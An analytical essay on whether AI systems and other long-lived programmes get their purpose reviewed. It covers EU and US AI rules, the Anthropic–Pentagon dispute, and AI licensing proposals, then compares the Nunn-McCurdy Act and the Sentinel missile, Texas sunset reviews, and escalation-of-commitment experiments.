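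The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the high-risk rules to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly. Providers can keep selling new units of the same model. A company that first sells a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged for years without a conformity assessment, while a rival that starts a day later would need one.

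The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products they sold lawfully, but it also gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged. It refers to changes in a system's design but not in its purpose, so it is unclear whether an old high-risk system put to a different high-risk use would lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing about them has changed. This is a one-time deadline, and authorities do not have to show that they still need the system.

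Legislators can reopen a purpose directly, as they did in the same amendments. They banned AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent, and banned anyone from using AI for that purpose. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also covers systems that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies to old systems too, because their exemption does not extend to banned practices.

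### What American agencies have to check

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs how federal agencies use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that could significantly affect the public. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces M-25-21 and an earlier memorandum under President Biden to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

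For each of these uses, an agency must test the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment, and monitor the AI's performance and any harm it does. The assessment must state the AI's intended purpose and expected benefit, and the agency must update it periodically. If the AI performs badly, the agency must stop using it until the problem is fixed, and must abandon it if the agency cannot properly reduce the risks. Agencies had 365 days to comply, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must publish the waiver.

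These rules come closer to a purpose review than the European ones. The threat detector whose alarms became less reliable as threats grew rarer would count as unmodified under the AI Act. Under the memorandum, monitoring should reveal the problem, and an honest update of the impact assessment would have to record a smaller benefit. But the agency reviews itself, on no fixed schedule, so nobody outside it would have to notice if the detector still performed well but no longer served any need.

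The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about it and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for 90 high-impact uses, including AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies. Four others were exempt from the rules because the department had retired them or moved them back to an earlier stage.

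Other answers were less convincing. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed both the monitoring plan and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department said it had shut nothing down, although its inventory showed it had retired one high-impact use. The department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about how people could appeal. The deadline clearly made some agencies act, but these examples are a good reason not to rely on agencies' own statements that they comply.

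An agency can also avoid the rules by deciding that a use is not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. In Europe, software that filters or ranks applicants counts as high-risk.

Government agencies do retire some of their AI. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 uses in the government's 2025 inventory, which leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. Agencies had retired about 320 of these, or roughly 9%. They may have dropped some because a better product came along, so the figure is weak evidence that anyone reconsidered what the AI was for.

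### The dispute over Claude

Reviewing the purpose of a general-purpose model such as Claude is harder because it can write software, summarise intelligence or help choose targets. CERRE notes that such systems usually have no assessed purpose to compare a new use with. Under the AI Act, a company that turns a general chatbot into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a new high-risk system. The Act is less clear about a company whose personnel staff simply start using the office chatbot to compare candidates. Where the law sets no purpose, much depends on the contract between supplier and customer.

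Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defence work.

Two courts ruled differently on two parallel designations made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic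 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

Both rulings concern how the government treated a supplier, and neither decides whether it should use Claude for surveillance or weapons. The appeals ruling could affect who can stop a model. If a company can lose government work for keeping the power to change a model, suppliers have a reason to give up that power, including the power to correct a model that turns out to be dangerous.

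### Supplier, user or legislature

Anthropic's strongest claim is that it knows better than any customer how Claude fails. A company is also generally free to decide what it will sell and to set conditions before it hands anything over. The Chicago scientists of 1945 also objected to a new purpose for their work, but they had no contract and could only write reports and petitions.

Conditions that a supplier adds later are harder to defend, because nobody elected Anthropic's managers and a commander who has planned around a model could lose it in the middle of an operation. A supplier's limits also apply only to its own products, so the government could turn to whichever company imposes the fewest.

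The Pentagon can argue that it answers to the president, Congress and the courts, and that American law already limits surveillance and the use of force. It could hardly ask a company's permission for each new use of a general-purpose model. But the law leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Users also have a poor record of questioning their own systems, as Nixon's reviews of Safeguard showed.

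Congress is better placed than either party to the contract to settle the two disputed uses, because they affect people outside it, such as the Americans whose data the government might search. A statute would bind every supplier and outlast any one defense secretary. But legislators are slow, and secrecy can keep them from learning how the military uses a model, as it kept Congress's auditors from seeing the nuclear war plan. Even with a statute, a supplier should be free to refuse a contract and to warn its customer about a dangerous fault. It has a much weaker claim to decide, after delivery, which lawful missions are worthwhile.

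Congress has not passed such a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but a review at that stage is too early to show whether a model's purpose still holds years later. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability could give a developer a financial reason to withdraw a faulty model. All three proposals focus on danger, so they would probably not affect a safe model with a pointless or objectionable use.

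Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One measure would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. This would restrict one use of a finished model, but only during that initial wait.

### Permission that runs out

Several researchers have proposed giving AI systems something like a dam's licence. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence that covers a particular deployment: the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people and controls that can stop it, and its intended use. Assessors score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and approve it only if every score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 70, a deployment scoring 90, 85, 40, 95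 and 88 would fail because of the 40, even though its average is almost 80.

An approved system receives a digital certificate with an expiry date. The issuer can suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious accident, a drift in the model's behaviour or a change in the law, and hospitals or insurers can check its status electronically. As written, Saparning defines two of the five scores as amounts of harm, so a more harmful system would score higher and pass more easily. Those two scales would have to be reversed. None of the five scores measures whether anyone still needs the system.

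Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, puts expiry dates on the evidence as well as on the permission. Each test result records exactly which version of the system it covers, when it expires and which components it depends on. A change then cancels only the affected evidence. The method breaks the expected loss from a given kind of failure into three parts:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average size of the harm

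Suppose an AI agent that pays refunds fails once in 1,000 requests, its safeguards miss one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $500. The expected loss is 5 cents a request. If an update invalidates the tests of the safeguards, the company can no longer rely on the one-in-ten figure. If the safeguards caught no failures, the expected loss would be 50 cents a request. The company has to test the safeguards again but can keep its other two figures. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

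A third approach lets a failed assumption reopen the argument for a system's safety. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, use the example of a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. It has to follow a fixed route, avoid restricted areas and stop if its battery runs low. Engineers divide the claim that the robot is safe into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and write down the assumptions behind them. The process then has four steps:

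1. Software watches the robot's sensors and controls for signs that an assumption is wrong.
2. If one fails, or confidence in a claim drops below a set level such as 95%, the software marks the claim as reopened.
3. Engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
4. They produce new evidence for the last two groups, starting with the claims that matter most for safety or cost least to check.

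Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design stage, so the monitoring is still a plan. Their assumptions are technical, but engineers could add another, such as that the store still contains material worth inspecting. If someone emptied the store, the software would then reopen the question of whether to have the robot at all, though a manager with the power to retire the robot would still have to act.

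Sunset clauses address purpose more directly. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) suggests that public bodies adopt a sunset clause when they introduce AI that makes decisions about people. After perhaps three years, they would evaluate whether the system had achieved what they hoped, and consider abolishing it if not. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) argues that cities should periodically recommission the AI systems they use to plan public space. A public body can write a sunset clause into a contract without a new law. However, sunset laws for government programmes have a mixed record.

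### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and often comes from private companies. Hatz replies that even an inexact comparison can be useful, because it can also show which policies will not transfer.

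An AI model can be harder to shut down than a nuclear reactor. A reactor is in one place, and a government that shuts it knows it has stopped. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone with the file can copy. Once a developer publishes them, a regulator can ban the model but cannot collect the copies, so anyone who wants to question the model's purpose has to do so before release. Some of the works Hatz reviews propose controlling advanced chips, much as governments control uranium and plutonium. That could limit how many copies people run at scale, but smaller models need less hardware.

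A model that runs only on its developer's computers is much easier to stop than a reactor. The developer can switch it off for every customer at once, without 30 years of dismantling. The difficulty is more likely to be that customers depend on it. They may have dismissed the staff who used to do the work or, like CERRE's hospital, built other systems around the model. A hosted model also keeps running until somebody decides to stop it, unlike the bombers under positive control.

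Frequent updates also make reviews hard to schedule. A reactor is largely the same machine at its second ten-yearly review as at its first, but a vendor may replace the model inside a hiring tool several times in a few years. A review tied to one model could therefore come after that model has been replaced, while the employer is still using the tool to rank applicants. M-25-21 already organises its duties around uses. A review date tied to the use would still apply after each update, and the employer would have to justify the ranking as well as the latest software.

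## How often forced reviews end a programme

Legislators can force a review by setting a deadline or a cost limit, but the reviewers may still let every programme continue. US weapons programmes and Texas state agencies have faced such reviews for more than 40 years, long enough to count how many programmes were cancelled and how many agencies were abolished. Psychologists have run experiments on why people keep paying for a failing project they started and what persuades them to stop.

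### The law on weapons that overrun their budgets

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982, after sharp rises in the cost of several weapons, including the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, Representative David McCurdy expected the threat of bad publicity to make senior officials ask whether a programme was still worth continuing at its new price. Senator John Tower was less hopeful, and in a 1981 Senate debate on an early version he compared reporting an overrun after the fact to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

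The Pentagon must tell Congress when a major programme's unit cost rises too far above its current or original estimate. Unit cost is the programme's total cost divided by the number of weapons.

| Type of breach | Rise over current estimate | Rise over original estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

Congress added the comparison with the original estimate in 2006, because the Pentagon could otherwise avoid a breach by issuing a new estimate. After a critical breach, officials have to find the cause and work out what changes or alternatives would cost. Since 2009 the law has presumed that the programme will end unless the Pentagon certifies to Congress that:

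- the programme is essential to national security;
- no alternative would meet the military's requirements at less cost;
- the new cost estimate is reasonable;
- the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control further cost growth.

If the Pentagon certifies the programme, it must normally withdraw the last development approval, restructure the programme and approve it again.

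The first two findings come closest to a review of purpose. The first is broad enough to cover whether the weapon's job still needs doing, although officials can satisfy it by citing existing policy. The second covers only alternatives that meet the existing requirements, so a cheaper weapon that did most of the job would not count.

The test also applies only while a weapon is in development or production. It leaves out operating and support costs, which can be two-thirds or more of a weapon's lifetime cost. A finished missile could therefore become twice as expensive to run, or lose its purpose entirely, without causing a breach.

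The law occasionally forces a review of a weapon that the military needs less than before, but only incidentally, because buying fewer units raises the cost of each. Suppose development costs $1 billion and each of 100 missiles costs another $10 million to build, so the unit cost is $20 million. If the Air Force then decides it needs only 50, the unit cost rises to $30 million. That 50% increase is a critical breach, even though the programme's total cost falls by $500 million.

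### How many programmes the law has ended

The Congressional Research Service counts 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015. Three programmes ended after breaches in that period: an armed reconnaissance helicopter, a new presidential helicopter and a set of radios for army vehicles. That is one termination for every eight breaches, though the share of programmes that ended is slightly higher because at least one programme had two critical breaches.

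The Project On Government Oversight's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* gives a lower rate of four terminations among 37 programmes. But the 37 include both kinds of breach, and the fourth termination, of a Navy missile defence system, was in 2001. The group, which campaigns against government waste, calls the process a "box-checking exercise" and wants to require congressional approval for any programme to continue after a critical breach. This would take the decision away from the department that wants the weapon, but members of Congress may want it just as much if it is built in their districts.

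Programmes are harder to end because reviews often come late. Of the 37 breaches, 20 came after production had begun, when programmes had spent much of their money and managers had fewer ways to change the design. Officials can also take up to 255 days from the first firm suspicion of a critical breach to certification, or slightly longer around the time of the president's annual budget.

The Pentagon also ends programmes outside the reviews that the law requires. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes three that had ended or were close to ending because of long development delays. The Army cancelled the M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years. The Navy cut a class of frigates from 20 ships to two. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites that had taken 13 years and cost more than $7 billion.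 The Pentagon had certified that system to continue after a critical breach in 2016.

### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, is the largest recent case under the law. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) gives its original expected cost as about $77.7 billion. The Pentagon let it enter full development in September 2020. On 18 January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical breach, with the projected cost at about $160 billion.

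In July 2024 the Department of Defense certified a modified Sentinel programme at $140.9 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate. William LaPlante, the under secretary who led the review, also withdrew the 2020 approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. Most of the cost increase came from building work rather than the missile. According to Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026), the Air Force had discovered it could not reuse the Minuteman silos.

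LaPlante had taken office in 2022, so he was not defending his own earlier approval, but he was responsible for approving Sentinel's next stage of development. The review also did not reopen the policy on which the department's announcement relied. The government had concluded in 2022 that the country still needed a modernised "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and anyone who accepted that would find it hard to argue that the new land-based missile was not essential.

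Outsiders cannot easily check how seriously officials considered other choices. Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had not released a public account of the six-month review. It also noted that the cost estimate excludes the missile's new warhead, which the government expects to cost $15.9 billion. With the warhead, the total is $156.8 billion.

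The Air Force has a serious argument for replacing missiles that are more than 50 years old. But GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) found that Sentinel's delays may require the Air Force to keep Minuteman III in service through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. This weakens any claim that the country has no time to reconsider. It does not prove that the old missiles are an acceptable alternative, because GAO warned that keeping them that long would be risky.

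The Pentagon plans to decide by the end of 2026 whether Sentinel can return to full development, and to publish a new cost estimate then. In September, Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* reported that the decision might come in December. The officials in charge have given little sign that they might refuse permission. In February, the head of Strategic Command told reporters that Sentinel was "not optional". By that month, workers were pouring concrete for new command centres, and the Air Force had taken a first Minuteman silo out of service to learn how to dismantle one.

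### Texas agencies that close unless legislators renew them

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and Texas followed in 1977. By the early 1980s about three dozen states had such laws, but roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended them, often because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few agencies being closed.

Texas kept its law, and its reviews are unusually close to purpose reviews. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public examines most agencies about every 12 years. Its staff must identify the problem the agency was meant to address and ask how far the agency has addressed it. The commission then holds hearings and makes recommendations. An agency has a year to close if the legislature does not pass a bill renewing it.

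By the early 2020s the legislature had abolished more than 90 agencies after these reviews and kept roughly four in five of those reviewed. About 40 of the abolished agencies closed outright, and other agencies took over functions from the rest. Many of the abolished bodies were small boards, so the share of state spending that ended is probably much smaller than the share of agencies.

The reviews are cheap. The commission spends a few million dollars every two years and estimates that its work since the early 1980s has saved or raised close to $1 billion. The commission produced that estimate to show its own value, and left out the time that agencies spend preparing for their reviews. Much of the saving comes from changing agencies rather than closing them.

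Critics argue that lobbying decides the outcome of many reviews. A licensing board matters a great deal to the people it licenses, because it can keep out competitors, but little to any one customer. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years in which an American state had stopped licensing an occupation, although many states had held sunset reviews of licensing boards. Their count supports the critics, but some boards may have survived because licensing protects the public.

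The closing date also gives legislators something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had used the renewal bill to press for an unrelated law on which public toilets transgender people could use. The dispute was not about whether Texas should license doctors, and the governor called a special session to save the board.

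Two years later, the two chambers could not agree on a plan to move the plumbing board's work to another agency, so the board was due to close. Governor Greg Abbott kept it open by using emergency powers left over from Hurricane Harvey. A Texas agency closes if legislators don't renew it, which is a much stricter default than the annual licences that keep a private dam running. Even so, the governor avoided that default once closure threatened something people depended on.

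### Experiments on people who keep paying

Lobbying and existing policy are not the only reasons why reviewers continue a failing programme. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published an experiment on escalation of commitment with 240 business students. Each played a financial manager at a company whose profits were falling, and the experiment had three steps:

1. Half the students chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, should receive $10 million for research. The other half read that an earlier manager had made the choice.
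2. All of them saw figures for the next five years. For half the students, the chosen division had improved, and for the other half it had declined.
3. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

The table gives the average amount that went to the division chosen the first time.

| Who made the first choice | The division improved | The division declined |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
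| An earlier manager | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Three of the groups gave the division slightly less than half the money. The students who had chosen it and then seen it decline gave it almost two-thirds, which was 39% more than students who inherited the same bad result gave. Staw argued that they wanted to justify their first decision.

Staw assigned students to the groups at random, so the difference in their decisions was probably not due to who was in each group. But the students were spending imaginary money, and putting more research money into a struggling division is not always a mistake. The experiment is better evidence that responsibility can change a decision than that the responsible students decided badly.

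Later results were mixed. In 1977 Staw and Frederick Fox asked people to make several decisions in a row and found that the effect of responsibility varied over time. In 1993 Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek adapted the task to marketing decisions and did not find that people responsible for the first decision committed more. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues did find that this responsibility increased commitment on average. The effect is probably real, but not strong or reliable enough to explain any particular government decision by itself.

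### New decision-makers and stopping rules

If people put more into a failing project to justify their earlier decisions, someone new should find it easier to stop. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput tested this outside the laboratory in 1997, using nine years of records from 132 California banks. Banks that replaced senior managers were more likely to recognise bad loans and write them off. New managers may have judged the loans more honestly, but they also had a reason to take losses early, while people would still blame their predecessors.

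Replacing someone may not help if the newcomer has the same preferences. In 2009 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that responsibility had much less effect once they accounted for people's preferences. People who choose a project usually like it, while some of those who inherit it would have chosen something else. By that reasoning, replacing the official who reviews Sentinel would change little if every candidate already believed in land-based missiles.

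Deciding in advance when to stop also helped participants in experiments. Itamar Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that people committed less to a losing product when they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course. In 1997 William Boulding and colleagues gave managers a failing product launch to judge. Committing to a stopping rule beforehand, or bringing in a new decision-maker, worked better than giving them more information.

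A critical breach of the Nunn-McCurdy thresholds leads to another decision rather than an automatic stop, so officials can still explain why the programme is an exception. An automatic stop, however, would end programmes for weapons that the country still needed and whose builders had merely made a bad estimate.

Such rules also give people a reason to hide bad news. Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley found in 2002 that bank officers were reluctant to downgrade struggling borrowers when a downgrade would bring closer monitoring or a new officer. Weapons managers have a similar incentive. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report that the Marine Corps cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

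### What termination counts miss

A low termination rate can mean that reviewers approve everything or that weak programmes end before anyone reviews them. Suppose 31 programmes are heading for critical breaches and ten of them deserve to end. If reviewers see all 31 and judge them correctly, they end ten, or about a third. If the threat of review instead makes managers drop seven of the ten early, reviewers see 24 programmes and end three. The same ten programmes end in both cases, but the termination rate falls to one in eight, which is the real figure for 2007 to 2015.

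The evidence that the law deters overruns is weak. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports an average of 2.4 breaches a year over the ten years from 2012, down from about 5.7 over the 13 years from 1997. Congress introduced the presumption of termination between those periods. But the Pentagon also had tighter budgets, better cost estimates and fewer new programmes. Few analysts give the law much credit for the fall in cost growth.

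Officials sometimes act before a breach. GAO reported in 2011 that the US military's Joint Staff had set up an early "trip wire" review of programmes with rising costs, to find the causes while managers could still address them. If such a review led to a cheaper design, it might prevent the breach, and it would not appear in any count of terminations.

Sentinel has changed considerably since its breach. Senior officers reconsidered the size of its launch control centres, and the Air Force is reworking the silo design. The first five test flights, starting in 2027, will now launch from an above-ground pad so that engineers can learn how the missile performs before a silo is ready. These changes may save money and prevent failures, and a count that records Sentinel only as "not terminated" does not reflect them. However, they concern how to build the missile, not whether the country needs it.
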